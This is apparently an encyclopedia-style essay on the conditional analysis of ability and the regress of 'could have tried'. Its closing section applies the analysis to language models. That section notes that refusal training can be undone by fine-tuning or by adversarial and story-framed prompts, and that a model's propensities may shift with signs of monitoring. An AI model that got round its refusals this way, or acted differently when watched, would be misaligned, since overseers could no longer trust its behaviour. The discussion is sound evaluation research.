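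Holguín and Lederman deny that everyone is always able to try. They imagine a chip in someone's brain that causes a fatal stroke as soon as it detects the brain activity that would normally come before a particular attempt. They claim only that trying to try is the same as trying. This solves a different regress, about how we act. If we do things by trying to do them, and try by trying to try, it may seem that we could never get started. But if all these descriptions refer to the same thing, there is only one thing to do. This doesn't solve the regress about ability, because the man with the aversion cannot do that one thing.

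### Why Kittle calls the analysis circular

In his 2023 article, Kittle finds the same circularity, starting from the view that trying is simply acting, under another description. The question "Can he try to take a candy?" is then about whether he can act in a certain way. The conditional analysis was supposed to explain that ability, so Kittle calls the versions with "try" viciously circular.

*Let me go and try* (2021) supports his premise with a simple account of "try". On this account, "he tried to open the door" means that he did something, whatever it was, with the intention of opening it. "He can try to take a candy" then means that there is something he can do with the intention of taking one, and "can" here is plainly about action.

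Kittle sometimes overstates his point. He writes that the question of whether someone can try just is the original question, but the two can have different answers. For example, I can try to lift a piano, but I can't lift it. It would be more accurate to call them questions of the same kind, which is still enough to make the analysis circular as a general account of ability. The circle is easy to overlook because we usually know that a person can try and only want to know whether they would succeed. The conditional is useful in those cases, but it gives the wrong answer about the man with the candy because his difficulty is entirely in trying.

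### Why "choose" does better

A defender who uses "choose" can avoid the regress by exempting choosing from the analysis and giving a separate account of the ability to choose. The defender then applies the analysis only once.

How much better this is depends on whether anyone can provide the missing account. Aune's view that choosing is not voluntary might help a little, because "he can choose to" would then not be about an ability to act. But an inability to choose could still limit what he is able to do. As Kittle's thesis points out, one kind of impossibility can limit another. If something is impossible in the strictest sense, nobody is able to do it, whatever "able" means.

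"Choose" also covers fewer actions than "try". Kittle gives the example of Max, who usually runs five kilometres and agrees to run fifteen with a friend. Choosing to run that far isn't enough for him to finish, because he has to keep making an effort and several times talk himself out of stopping. Similarly, if Napoleon could have won at Waterloo, he would have done so by planning, giving orders and riding about the field, not merely by choosing to win. "Try" became popular because it covers all this activity, but that is also why an ability to try needs the same explanation as any other ability.

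Van Inwagen considered using "want" instead. Wanting isn't an action, so whether someone could have wanted something is not a question about what they could have done. He also pointed out that people do things they have no particular desire to do, so being unable to want something needn't make you unable to do it. Kittle replies that "want" has two meanings. In the ordinary sense, someone may want fudge every day and not eat it because it is unhealthy, and the analysis would wrongly imply that they can't eat it. In the sense of wanting something all things considered, nobody acts without wanting to, so being unable to want a red candy does make the man unable to take one, and Lehrer's objection returns.

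### Lehrer's objection and Chisholm's compared

Kittle treats the two arguments together as the Chisholm-Lehrer objection and dates Chisholm's part to 1966, although the 1964 lecture already contains the three statements. The arguments have a lot in common, but they establish different things.

Lehrer's example shows that the conditional is not sufficient for ability, but it doesn't show what we should add. For all the example shows, it might be enough to add that the agent has no phobias or similar disorders. This condition doesn't mention ability, so it wouldn't start a regress, though it might fail for other reasons.

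Chisholm gave no such example. He only asked his audience to suppose that the murderer could not have chosen differently, and a defender like Aune might say that this supposition contradicts (b). Lehrer's example is a good reply to that defender because it gives a reason why someone might be unable to choose. But Chisholm identified a condition that any case of this kind fails to meet. He stated it using "could", which is why the regress comes from his objection and not directly from Lehrer's.

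Chisholm and Lehrer also drew opposite conclusions about determinism. Chisholm said in his lecture that responsibility conflicts with it. His objection to the stratagem doesn't prove this, because it only removes one argument that the two are compatible. If determinism sometimes left people able to choose differently, both (b) and (c) could be true of a murderer whose act had causes. To rule this out, Chisholm needed his earlier claim that a man whose beliefs and desires cause him to act can't do anything else. Lehrer rejected the conditional analysis without accepting that claim. According to Šuster's *Lehrer and the Consequence Argument* (2012), Lehrer later proposed that a person could have done otherwise if they would have done so had they preferred to, and their preferences also met certain other conditions. He offered this as a sufficient condition for the ability, not an analysis of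 it.

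## Attempts to repair the analysis and stop the regress

Few philosophers tried to repair the conditional analysis after Lehrer's paper, and Kittle suggests two reasons. First, David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed ways to explain "can" in terms of possible worlds, without any "if". Second, in 1969 Harry Frankfurt convinced many people that someone can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done anything else, so philosophers who wanted to reconcile responsibility with determinism had less need for an account of "could have".

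Most repairs keep the conditional and add a condition to exclude the man with the aversion to red candy. The condition should exclude everyone who is unable to try, and nobody else. It must do so without mentioning what anyone is able to do, or the regress of trying starts again.

### Chisholm on what causes someone not to try

Chisholm offered a repair himself in 1967, in an account of what it is for something to be in a person's power. In the part of it that Kittle quotes, making A happen is directly in someone's power at a given moment if:

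- (a) there is an event X such that his undertaking to make X happen would cause A to happen, and
- (b) nothing at that moment is causally sufficient for his not undertaking to make X happen.

Undertaking is roughly the same as trying. Condition (a) is looser than the original analysis, because the person doesn't have to try to do A itself. Chisholm thought that we can do some things, such as closing our eyes, without being able to try to do them. Condition (b) replaces "he could have tried" with a claim about causes, so there is no new "could" to explain.

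If the man's aversion is causally sufficient for his not reaching into the bowl, he fails (b), and Chisholm correctly counts him as unable. But if determinism is true, there is always a sufficient cause when someone doesn't try to do something, so on this analysis nobody has it in their power to do anything they don't try to do. Chisholm could accept this because he thought determinism rules out responsibility, but people who wanted the analysis to show that the two are compatible could not.

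Kittle argues that (b) is too weak. In his example, determinism is false, and at one o'clock Kasumi is deciding whether to ride her bike or read a novel. She doesn't know that a purchase last month entered her in a prize draw. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone at 1:05 to say she has won a car, which she could then claim just by confirming her details. The call doesn't come. It is still true that if she tried to confirm her details at 1:06, she would get the car, and nothing before 1:05 guaranteed that she wouldn't try. So, according to Kittle, Chisholm has to say that it was in her power to claim the car, although she didn't know there was a car to claim. Kittle's explanation is that it was possible that Kasumi would claim the car, but it was not possible *for* Kasumi to claim it.

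Chisholm could reply that (b) concerns causes at the moment of trying. By 1:06 no call has come, and Kasumi's ignorance is presumably enough to ensure that she doesn't try to claim anything. But we can change Lehrer's example to avoid this reply. Suppose that, at any moment, there is one chance in ten thousand that a random event in the man's brain will release him from his aversion. Then nothing guarantees that he won't reach for the candy, so he satisfies both conditions. Yet it would be strange to say that a tiny chance of losing his phobia makes him able to take one.

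### Davidson on desires and beliefs

Donald Davidson concluded from Chisholm's argument that if we explain "can" with an if-clause, the main verb of that clause must not be a verb of action, or any other verb for which it makes sense to ask whether someone can do it. "Try" and "choose" both fail this test. He proposed, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a person can do something intentionally if they do it whenever they have desires and beliefs that rationalise it, meaning that give them a reason to do it. For example, wanting a red candy and believing that reaching into the bowl is a way to get one rationalise reaching into the bowl. This stops the regress because wanting and believing are not actions.

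The encyclopedia objects that the man's aversion makes him incapable of wanting a red candy. If he had the desire and the belief, he would take one, so he satisfies Davidson's condition and wrongly counts as able to take one. On this view, Lehrer's objection requires only that the person's state prevent him from having something he needs to act, whether or not the analysis uses a verb of action.

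Davidson's proposal works for an aversion that comes between wanting and acting, but not for one that prevents the wanting. Many people with phobias badly want to do the thing they can't bring themselves to do, such as getting on a plane to visit a daughter. If the man would love a red candy, knows how to get one and still can't reach for it, the conditional is false of him, and Davidson correctly counts him as unable.

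It also excludes too many people, such as someone who wants fudge but leaves it alone because it is unhealthy. She has a desire and a belief that rationalise eating it, and although she doesn't eat it, she could.

### Peacocke on possibilities we can't ignore

Christopher Peacocke kept the conditional with "try" and, in 1999, added that the possibility of the person's trying must be a close one. Roughly, a possibility is distant if we can reasonably rely on its not happening, and close otherwise. Suppose there are toxic fumes outside a railway carriage. If the carriage is well sealed, the possibility that the fumes will get in is distant. If only a lucky arrangement of suitcases keeps them out, that possibility is close, though the passengers breathe clean air in both cases.

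We can rely on Lehrer's man not to try to take a red candy, so Peacocke counts him as unable to take one. Peacocke's condition also gives the right answer about Kasumi, because we can reasonably ignore one chance in ten thousand. Since the condition doesn't depend on whether anything is causally sufficient for not trying, it doesn't imply that determinism takes away all our unused abilities.

The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which the aversion to red candy is a temporary, unpredictable mood. While the mood lasts, the person is no more able to take a red candy than Lehrer's man is. But the mood could easily have been absent, so we can't rely on her not trying, and Peacocke has to count her as able.

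A defender might reply that we should hold the mood fixed and consider only possibilities in which she has it. This gives the right answer, but we need a reason for holding the mood fixed when we don't hold other passing states fixed. If she didn't try because she had just had lunch and wasn't hungry, she would still be able to take a candy. The obvious difference is that the mood makes her unable to try and the lunch doesn't, but ability is the notion we were trying to explain.

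Peacocke's condition also excludes some people who are able. We can rely completely on a loving mother not to try to poison her child, so her trying is at least as distant a possibility as the man reaching for the candy. Most people would still say she could do it.

The encyclopedia casts doubt on the whole strategy by citing what happened in the theory of knowledge. In 1963, Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Philosophers have looked for the missing condition ever since, without much success.

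### Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan on practical availability

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan give the most detailed repair in *Agentive Modals* (2016), which aims to explain the meaning of sentences about what people can do. On their account, S can do A if and only if there is a practically available action B such that S would do A if S tried to do B. In the notation of the regress, Can(A) is true if and only if T(B) > A is true for some available B.

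As in Chisholm's condition (a), B can be different from A. This helps with the case of David, who can breathe normally but would start breathing oddly if he tried to. He would breathe normally if he tried to do something else, such as work on a paper. It also helps with the case of Jones, a skilled golfer who misses an easy shot because of a gust of wind. He would have made the shot if he had aimed just to the right of a certain tree, so he was able to make it even though he tried and failed.

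The account also avoids a contradiction. Suppose someone has wired a lift wrongly, so that the button marked "1" leads to the basement and the button marked "B" leads to the first floor, and John doesn't know this. On the original analysis, "he can't avoid the basement" means that he would end up there if he tried to avoid it, which is true because he would press "1". By the same reasoning, he can't avoid the first floor either, but he can't be bound to go to both. On the new account, he can't avoid the basement only if he would end up there whichever available action he tried, and this is false.

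The restriction to available actions matters most for people who would succeed if they tried. John has decided to see a film, and when Ann invites him to dinner, he tells her that he isn't able to come. This seems true, even though he would get there if he tried. Mandelkern and colleagues explain that dinner isn't available because he has decided against it. If Ann replies that he is able to come and should just skip the film, she makes dinner available again, and her claim seems true. So what is available depends partly on the conversation.

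Typically, an action is available to a person if, given the goal of doing A or of not doing A, she could reasonably conclude in favour of doing it and she knows that it is a way to achieve that goal. Suppose Lizzie is on a plane that is losing height. One of the hundred buttons on the console turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel, but she doesn't know which is which. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, she shouldn't say "I can". She can press any of the buttons, including the right one, but pressing it isn't available to her as a way of turning on the autopilot, because she doesn't know that it would work.

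Someone who knew about the console could still say, "She can turn it on; she just has to press the seventh button." Mandelkern and colleagues call this the objective reading of "can", on which we take into account all the relevant facts about the person's situation. On the subjective reading, we take into account only what she knows about it. An expert darts player who doesn't know that his darts are unusually heavy can still hit the bullseye on the objective reading, because he only has to compensate for the weight. But a small child can't, even on this reading, because nothing she could try would reliably work.

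Mandelkern and colleagues aren't completely convinced that Lehrer's man would take a red candy if he tried, but they are willing to grant it. They say that someone with such a severe phobia couldn't reasonably conclude in favour of taking one, so taking one is not available to him and he can't do it.

### A phobia that nobody has noticed

Kittle points out that people can have a phobia without knowing it. Suppose Larry doesn't know about his phobia. It stops him from trying to take a red candy, but he can still think about taking one and decide in favour of it. His decision isn't unreasonable, and he would take one if he tried. So taking a candy is available to him, and the account implies that he can take one, although he can't even try.

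Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, describe a similar case in which Mari has a phobia of red candy, but her therapist has convinced her that she doesn't. Kearl and Wallace expect the same problem wherever what someone can do differs from what they could reasonably decide to do. For example, someone who is upset or distracted may reason badly about what to do without losing the ability to do it. People also lose some skills when they think too hard about using them.

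Kittle adds that people are able to do irrational things that they could not reasonably conclude in favour of. We also say that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction, though it can't conclude anything. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that when we say a lift can carry three thousand pounds, the one who would try is its operator, much as Moore relied on the crew of his steamship. But an asteroid doesn't need an operator. In 2024 seminar notes, Mandelkern mentions another approach, which replaces trying with a "test condition". For people the condition is trying, and for things that don't try it is something else.

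Kearl and Wallace think that the objective reading gives the right answer about Mari. Given all the facts, including her phobia, it wouldn't be reasonable for her to conclude in favour of taking a candy. But knowing about her phobia would only show Mari that she could not carry out her decision, whereas Jones would have known where to aim if he had known about the gust of wind. We therefore have to know what Mari is able to try before we can say what is available to her. Kearl and Wallace conclude that the account assumes the ability to perform basic actions, which are things we do without having to do anything else, such as raising an arm.

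Mandelkern and colleagues expected this kind of worry. They grant that facts about someone's abilities can affect what it is reasonable for that person to decide, and say that their aim is "elucidation, not reductive analysis". In his seminar notes, Mandelkern says more directly that by default only actions the person can try to do are available. This excludes Larry and Mari immediately, but it puts "can try" into the condition.

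Whether this matters depends on what we want from the account. Kearl and Wallace say that a theory of what sentences with "can" mean may take some abilities for granted, but a theory of what abilities are must not. This seems right. The account explains a lot about why we say that John can't come to dinner or that Lizzie can't turn on the autopilot, but not what it is for Larry to be unable to try.

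### Kittle's dilemma

Kittle turns these failures into a dilemma for anyone who adds a condition to the conditional with "try". If the condition is not an adequate account of being able to try, someone like Larry will satisfy it and wrongly count as able. If it is adequate, it is already an account of being able to act, since trying is simply acting, and we could use it without the conditional.

The added conditions of Chisholm, Peacocke and Mandelkern and colleagues all seem to fail in the way the dilemma predicts, at least if they can't rely on the notion of ability. But it is less clear that an adequate condition would make the conditional useless. Suppose we had a correct account of being able to try to lift a piano, that is, to get hold of it and heave. We couldn't assume that applying the same account to lifting the piano would identify who is strong enough, so we might still need to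 add that the person would lift it if they heaved.

The dilemma is more convincing if we apply it only to people who are unable to try. The conditional gives the wrong answer about them, so the added condition alone has to exclude them.

### Dispositions, obstacles and rates of success

Other philosophers think the conditional was the wrong tool from the start, because it also fails for simpler properties such as fragility. A glass stuffed with packaging is fragile, but it would not break if struck. Michael Fara (2008) therefore proposes analysing abilities as dispositions. A person has the ability to do A in certain circumstances if and only if she has the disposition to do A when, in those circumstances, she tries to. This helps with Austin's missed putt, because a disposition to succeed can survive an occasional failure.

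The dispositional analysis seems not to help with Lehrer's man, who might well have a disposition to take a candy when he tries. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to behave in a certain way in conditions it cannot be in. He says a rubber ball nailed to a wall so that it can't fall is no more disposed to bounce when dropped than to melt when dropped. Similarly, a man who can't try has no disposition to do anything when he tries.

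Vetter and Jaster find this hard to believe, and so does Randolph Clarke. How bouncy a ball is seems to depend on what it is made of, and nailing it to a wall doesn't change that. Salt in an unbreakable container is still soluble. Fara also needs a special sense of "cannot", because someone could take out the nail or cure the phobia, so in a broad sense the ball can fall and the man can try. In the man's case, that special sense seems to be the one we wanted to explain.

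Kadri Vihvelin's version relies on a bundle of dispositions. The bundle includes the disposition to take a candy when one tries, and may also include dispositions to form intentions in response to desires and beliefs and to reason about what to do. A patient in a coma might keep the first disposition and lack some of the others. Vetter and Jaster reply that a coma could leave every disposition in the bundle intact and prevent only the desires and beliefs that would trigger them, as in the case of Betty, who couldn't start her sum. They conclude that adding dispositions only moves the problem.

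David Lewis sketched an account in 2001, published only in 2020, on which someone is able to do something if there is a basic action that would cause or constitute it, and no obstacle to performing that action. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action even if things were a little different. As Kearl and Wallace read this, a lasting phobia is an obstacle, so Lewis gets the candy case right. They object that being able to try then means only that nothing robustly causes you not to try, which makes basic abilities too easy to have. Lewis also counted a preference as an obstacle when the reasons against acting are overwhelming. This suggests that the mother is unable to poison her child, though he might say that this is one thing we mean by "I can't".

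Jaster looks at many possible situations instead of only the closest one. On her account, people have an ability if they succeed in a sufficient proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to do the thing. One missed putt then matters little, and a golfer who succeeds more often has more of the ability. The coma patient is still a problem, since she would raise her arm in nearly all the situations in which she intended to. Jaster therefore adds an "existential requirement", that there must be relevant situations in which the person has the intention. If the patient is in a coma in all the relevant situations, she never intends to raise her arm in them, so she lacks the ability.

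What someone is able to do then depends largely on which situations are relevant. The person with the passing mood would succeed on most days, so she has a general ability to take a red candy. She lacks the specific ability if we consider only situations in which she is in that mood. An advantage of this approach is that we can describe both abilities in the same way. But we still need to explain why we keep her mood the same and let her appetite vary when we ask about her specific ability.

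### Stopping at reasons or at personality

Two recent defences of conditional accounts come from philosophers who want to show that determinism is compatible with being able to act differently. Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, treats acting and intending separately. According to him, S is able to do A if:

- doing A is in S's repertoire,
- S would do A, because of intending to, if S intended to, and
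- S is able to intend to do A.

S is able to intend to do A if intending to do A is also in S's repertoire and S would intend it if S had reason to. To avoid counting a fluke as a response to reasons, he requires the response to fit a pattern. For example, someone who would refuse to vote for a candidate bribed by three companies should also refuse to vote for one bribed by four.

Schlosser stops the regress at reasons, arguing that it makes no sense to ask whether we control our reasons voluntarily, because we are supposed to respond to them, not choose them. This is more convincing than stopping at trying, since having a reason is not something we do. It also improves on Davidson's proposal, because its appeal to a repertoire lets it exclude people who could not form the intention.

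Schlosser considers Alan, who is so terrified of spiders that he can't even choose to lift one. Forming that intention is not in Alan's repertoire, so he doesn't meet Schlosser's conditions for being able to lift a spider. Schlosser doesn't conclude that Alan is unable to lift one, because the conditions are only sufficient for ability. He dropped the claim that they are also necessary, partly because of Austin's putt.

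But the repertoire consists of general abilities, which Schlosser doesn't try to analyse. He says it is clear, by hypothesis, that Alan lacks the ability to form the intention. This is fair in an argument about determinism, because his opponents agree that people have general abilities in a deterministic world. However, it means that he reaches the right verdict about Alan by assuming that Alan lacks this ability.

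Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, keep more of the person fixed. Two versions of their account assume determinism, and one of these keeps the laws of nature the same but lets the past differ. In that version, someone could have acted differently if they do so in a possible world where some of their desires are different but their "personality frame" is the same. This frame includes their skills, stable character traits, most basic desires (such as the desire to live) and desires about which desires to act on. Any outside facts that influenced what they actually did must also be the same.

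Lehrer's man can't take a red candy, because his phobia is part of his frame, so he has it in every world we consider. Someone might object that in some of these worlds a distraction makes him forget his phobia just as he passes the bowl. Sekatskaya and Schurz answer that a distraction would change the outside facts. In a case of Clarke's, Bob intends to wave to Cathy, but a momentary fault in his brain stops him from even trying. Sekatskaya and Schurz say that for that moment he lacks the normal brain function his ability to wave depends on, and their account holds this lack fixed too.

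The passing mood is harder for Sekatskaya and Schurz to handle. A mood isn't a stable trait, so it seems not to belong to the frame. If it doesn't, there would be a world in which the person has the same frame and wants a red candy, and she would count as able to take one. They say that the frame includes phobias and other irresistible impulses, so they could include the mood because it is irresistible while it lasts. But an irresistible impulse is one that the person is unable to resist, so we would again be using the notion of ability to decide what to keep fixed.

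Their account also implies that a man whose basic desires include staying alive can't refuse to hand his wallet to a robber with a gun. They welcome this result and hold that this sense of "can" is the one that matters to free will. Most people would use "can" more broadly here and say that he could have refused but would have been foolish to.

Kearl and Wallace doubt that any conditional account will work. They argue that every one so far has either had counterexamples or taken some ability for granted, so the next one probably will too. They offer this only as a reason for scepticism, and suggest starting from a basic kind of ability instead. John Maier, for example, doesn't analyse what it is to have an action as an option. He says that people have a general ability to do something if they normally have it as an option. On this view, taking a red candy is not one of the man's options.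 There is no regress, because there is no analysis of options to repeat, but the view also doesn't explain why he lacks this one.

### The proposals compared

The table shows how the main proposals handle four people who each lack the ability in question. Three can't try to take a red candy, one because of a lasting aversion, one because of a passing mood, and one because of a phobia they don't know about. The fourth, Kasumi, doesn't know that she could win a car.

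| Proposal | Lasting aversion | Passing mood | Unnoticed phobia | Prize draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | Able | Able | Able | Able |
| Chisholm (1967) | Unable | Unable, unless the mood might lift by chance at that moment | Unable | Able, according to Kittle |
| Davidson | Able, if the aversion prevents the desire | Able, if the mood prevents the desire | Unable, if he can still want a candy | Able |
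| Peacocke | Unable | Able | Unable, if we can rely on his not trying | Unable |
| Mandelkern and colleagues | Unable | Unable, if she knows about the mood | Able on the subjective reading, unable on the objective one | Unable |
| Fara | Unable | Unable, if trying counts as impossible during the mood | Unable | Depends on what counts as possible |
| Jaster | Unable, if he has the aversion in all relevant situations | Unable, if she is in the mood in all relevant situations | Unable, if he has the phobia in all relevant situations | Depends on whether the call comes in any relevant situation |
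| Schlosser | Doesn't count as able | Doesn't count as able | Doesn't count as able | Doesn't apply, because she lacks the knowledge and opportunity |
| Sekatskaya and Schurz | Unable | Able, unless the mood is part of her personality frame | Unable | Unable |

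## Language models that would succeed but do not try

Refusal training can put a language model in a position like the man's with the bowl of red candy. In 2024, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, used the conditional analysis to explain claims about what models can do, and they encountered Lehrer's problem.

### Adding "if it tried"

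Harding and Sharadin start from what they take to be the usual view among people who test models, that a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably does it. On this view, a model that does badly because of a clumsy prompt may still be able to do the task. Similarly, Kevin, a character in many of their examples, can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he keeps that ability in a room too dim for him to use it. The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. A program that picked every word at random would very occasionally answer a sum correctly, but it wouldn't be able to add.

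Their objection is that someone can succeed reliably while doing something else. Kevin might have seen all the vases before, with their labels, and remember which is which. Or he might be separating shabby vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be shabby. Models do similar things. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 finding that BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from others largely by following simple rules, such as answering yes whenever the statements shared enough words. It did worse on examples for which the rules gave the wrong answer.

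So they add an if-clause. On their analysis, a model can do A if and only if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across the range of questions that call for A: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing A, then the model succeeds in doing A. They call the if-clause "trying" for convenience, and they don't claim that a model has a will or is an agent. The short version, that a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried", has since appeared in the literature on testing, for instance in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

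By "the model", Harding and Sharadin mean only the weights and the architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses the weights. The prompt, the sampling settings and any output filter are background conditions. If a perfect filter stops every harmful answer before a user sees it, the model still has the general ability to produce such answers, although the model and filter together lack it. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) compare this to a glass that is still fragile inside a protective box.

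Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly got the car wash question wrong until Jo told it how to set out its answer. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, it was able to answer correctly all along, because one set of favourable background conditions is enough. This assumes that 17 right answers out of 20 are reliable enough and that the model would do as well on similar questions. People's abilities can also depend on particular conditions. Kittle imagines Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only while listening to classical music. There are no normal conditions for this feat, but we would still say that each of them can do it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair comparison of two models gives each one the conditions under which it does best, as long as it is really trying under them.

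### How to tell whether a model tried

Harding and Sharadin propose a test that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The output counts as directed at the task if and only if:

- it changes when someone changes the input in a way that is relevant to the task, and
- it stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that isn't relevant.

Their example is the sum 23 + 34. Imagine three prompts, each of which gets the answer 57. One just asks the question. Another tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks it. The last tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and then asks it. We can't tell the three answers apart by looking at them, but we can by changing the prompts. This is what we would expect to see:

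| Prompt | Answer | Answer if 23 becomes 24 | Answer if "plus" replaces "+" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Output 57" and the question | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| "Output a random number" and the question | 57 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | No |

We can also check the rival explanations. If the model given the second prompt is only repeating the number it was told to output, then putting 61 in the instruction should make it answer 61.

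A relevant change has to be one that changes the right answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 changes both numbers, but a model that is adding should still answer 57. This change can still help distinguish adding from multiplying, because a model that was multiplying would change its answer from 782 to 792. Harding and Sharadin make the general point that to rule out a rival explanation, we need a change for which the two explanations predict different outputs.

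They also admit that the test is limited. In translation, almost any change to the text is relevant, so the second half of the test has hardly anything to use. If a model may have memorised a question, it is unclear how much rewording makes the question new. And no test of this kind can separate two abilities that always lead to the same outputs. They expect we will sometimes have to look at the calculations inside the model.

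The test usually gives the right answer about refusals. If a model replies "I can't help with that" whether we ask how to pick a padlock or a bicycle lock, its output hasn't responded to a relevant change, so the test implies that it didn't try. But suppose it replies "I can't explain how to pick a padlock", replaces "padlock" with "bicycle lock" when the request changes, and gives the same reply when we only reword the request. Read literally, the test then implies that the model tried to explain how to pick the lock.

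Harding and Sharadin can answer that the test is only one way of applying their analysis, and that the best explanation of this sentence is clearly that the model is declining. That seems right, but then someone has to judge what best explains an output. They had hoped the test might replace some such judgments. Their example is a 2023 study of adversarial prompts by Andy Zou and colleagues, who counted a prompt as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at a harmful request, whether or not its instructions were correct. The polite refusal suggests that these judgments will be hard to automate by comparing outputs alone.

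### What refusal training changes

If we ignore successes by coincidence, the chance that a model does a task under a given prompt is the product of two chances:

P(does A) = P(tries to do A) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

A model that tries in 2% of runs and succeeds in 90% of its attempts does the task in 1.8% of runs. A low score can therefore come from rarely trying or from often failing when it tries. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction, though not this calculation, to separate the effects of different techniques. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps partly by getting the model to try the intended task instead of some other one. Telling it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

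They argue that refusal training greatly reduces how often a model tries to do harmful things but hardly affects whether it would succeed if it tried. The training changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and the usual methods penalise large shifts in the model's outputs. A small amount of further fine-tuning can undo refusal training, and some prompts get round it. This is evidence that the ability is still there, but only for the methods in use when they were writing. A method designed to remove knowledge might do more.

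Harding and Sharadin's procedure for testing models reflects this view. The tester runs the model on many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts, and measures how often the rest succeed. A model that declines 98 out of 100 requests and does well on the other two therefore isn't scored at 2%. They warn against relying on a handful of attempts, and two successes are too few to show that a model is reliable.

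### The perfect refuser

Harding and Sharadin then consider refusal training that works perfectly, so that a model never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt, including prompts written to trick it. They think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. But we might still judge that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, and then their analysis implies that it can. They recognise this as Chisholm's and Lehrer's problem. In a footnote they add that they are unsure whether the conditional has a determinate truth value, because their notion of trying is so thin.

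There is a further reason to doubt it. When we ask what the man would do if he tried to take a red candy, we imagine the same man with a weaker aversion. We can't do this with the model, because Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and treat a fine-tuned model as a new one, so less strict training would have produced a different model. With the weights fixed, only the background conditions and the random sampling can vary, and we have supposed that none of these variations leads to an attempt. So this model does not try in any possible situation, and on Lewis's account the conditional is trivially true.

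This problem extends well beyond hate speech. A program that answers "No" to everything never tries to prove a theorem, so it is trivially true that it proves theorems whenever it tries, and the analysis as stated implies that it can prove them. Harding and Sharadin's test procedure gives no result for this program, because no outputs are left to score once the tester discards the non-attempts.

The simplest repair is to add that the model must actually try under the background conditions in question. This is close to Jaster's requirement that there be relevant situations in which a person has the intention, and it too has the advantage of not mentioning what anyone can do. It correctly excludes the program that prints "No", and it counts the perfect refuser as unable. But it is all or nothing, so a model that would try under a single bizarre prompt out of trillions would meet it as fully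 as one that tries whenever someone asks.

### Availability as probability

Harding and Sharadin suggest a different repair, which is to adopt Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan's account, based on trying some practically available action.

This changes the original conditional in two ways, which deal with different problems. Harding and Sharadin mention a dancer who gets so nervous when she tries to dance that she only flails about. She would dance if she tried to do something else, such as keep up a conversation with her partner. Allowing the action tried to differ from the one we are asking about therefore helps her count as able. Unlike her, the perfect refuser never tries to do the task. Letting it do the task by trying something else only makes it easier for it to count as able, so the requirement that the action be available has to exclude it.

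For Mandelkern and colleagues, whether an action is available depends mainly on what the agent could reasonably decide to do, which is hard to apply to a language model. Harding and Sharadin propose instead that an action is available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to do it. In symbols:

availability of A = the sum of P(y | x, B) over every text y that counts as doing A

Here x is the prompt, B is the rest of the background conditions, and P(y | x, B) is the probability that the model outputs y. Writing a limerick is highly available to most models when the prompt asks for one and hardly available when the prompt is about tax. Making a cup of tea isn't available to a model that only produces text, because no text counts as making tea.

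The perfect refuser has no chance of producing hate speech under any prompt, so hate speech isn't available to it and it counts as unable to produce it. Using probability also stops the regress of trying, because we can state the probability of a text without saying what the model can do.

Being unable to try is therefore a matter of degree. The usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every word a probability above zero. Unless the software cuts off the least likely words, every possible text has some chance of appearing, and no model is strictly a perfect refuser. Refusal training might reduce the chance of an attempt from one in two to one in a million, and more training might reduce it to one in a billion. The ability to try does not disappear at any particular point in this process, just as Broad's morphine addict did not become unable to resist on any particular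 day.

Being unable to try also depends on the prompt. The same model might attempt a task once in a thousand runs when someone asks plainly and in half of all runs when the request is part of a story. So we can't say whether a model can try until we specify a prompt or a range of prompts. Defenders of the theories about people struggled to explain why we should keep a passing mood fixed but let someone's appetite vary. Models are easier in this respect, because we can list everything we are keeping fixed and distinguish what a model can do under a particular prompt from what it can do under at least one prompt. We still have to decide which prompts to include.

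Like Peacocke's condition, the proposal also gives the wrong answer about the mother who would never poison her child, because it counts unlikely actions as unavailable. Harding and Sharadin could reply that their account covers only models, but we might have the same sort of evidence about a model as we have about the mother. We know that she can poison a drink because she can pour things into cups. Similarly, if a model writes convincing insults for a villain in a play but declines to write them to a real person, it seems natural to say that it could.

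Kittle's dilemma also applies. If the available action is doing the task, then a model to which it is highly available usually does the task, and the conditional adds nothing. For the conditional to add something, we have to ask how available an attempt is, including an attempt that fails. This brings us back to the product of two chances, with availability as the chance of trying. But very small probabilities then cause difficulty. If a model outputs a correct recipe once in ten billion runs through a fluke of random sampling, the recipe would almost certainly not reappear if we reran the model or reworded the prompt. By Harding and Sharadin's own test, the model didn't attempt the task, although its output counts as doing it.

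### Ability and inclination

Voudouris and colleagues would instead say that a model that always declines could keep the capability and lack only the propensity, since they regard the two as independent. They treat both as dispositions, like fragility. A capability is a disposition to behave in a way that depends on how demanding the task is, such as the number of digits in a sum. A propensity depends on incentives, such as whether the prompt presents an action as justified, whether the user seems malicious, or whether there are signs of monitoring. They say that changing the incentives changes "what the system is disposed to attempt". They accept that a model might be able to work out how to make a harmful chemical and never show this in any test that it would be ethical to run.

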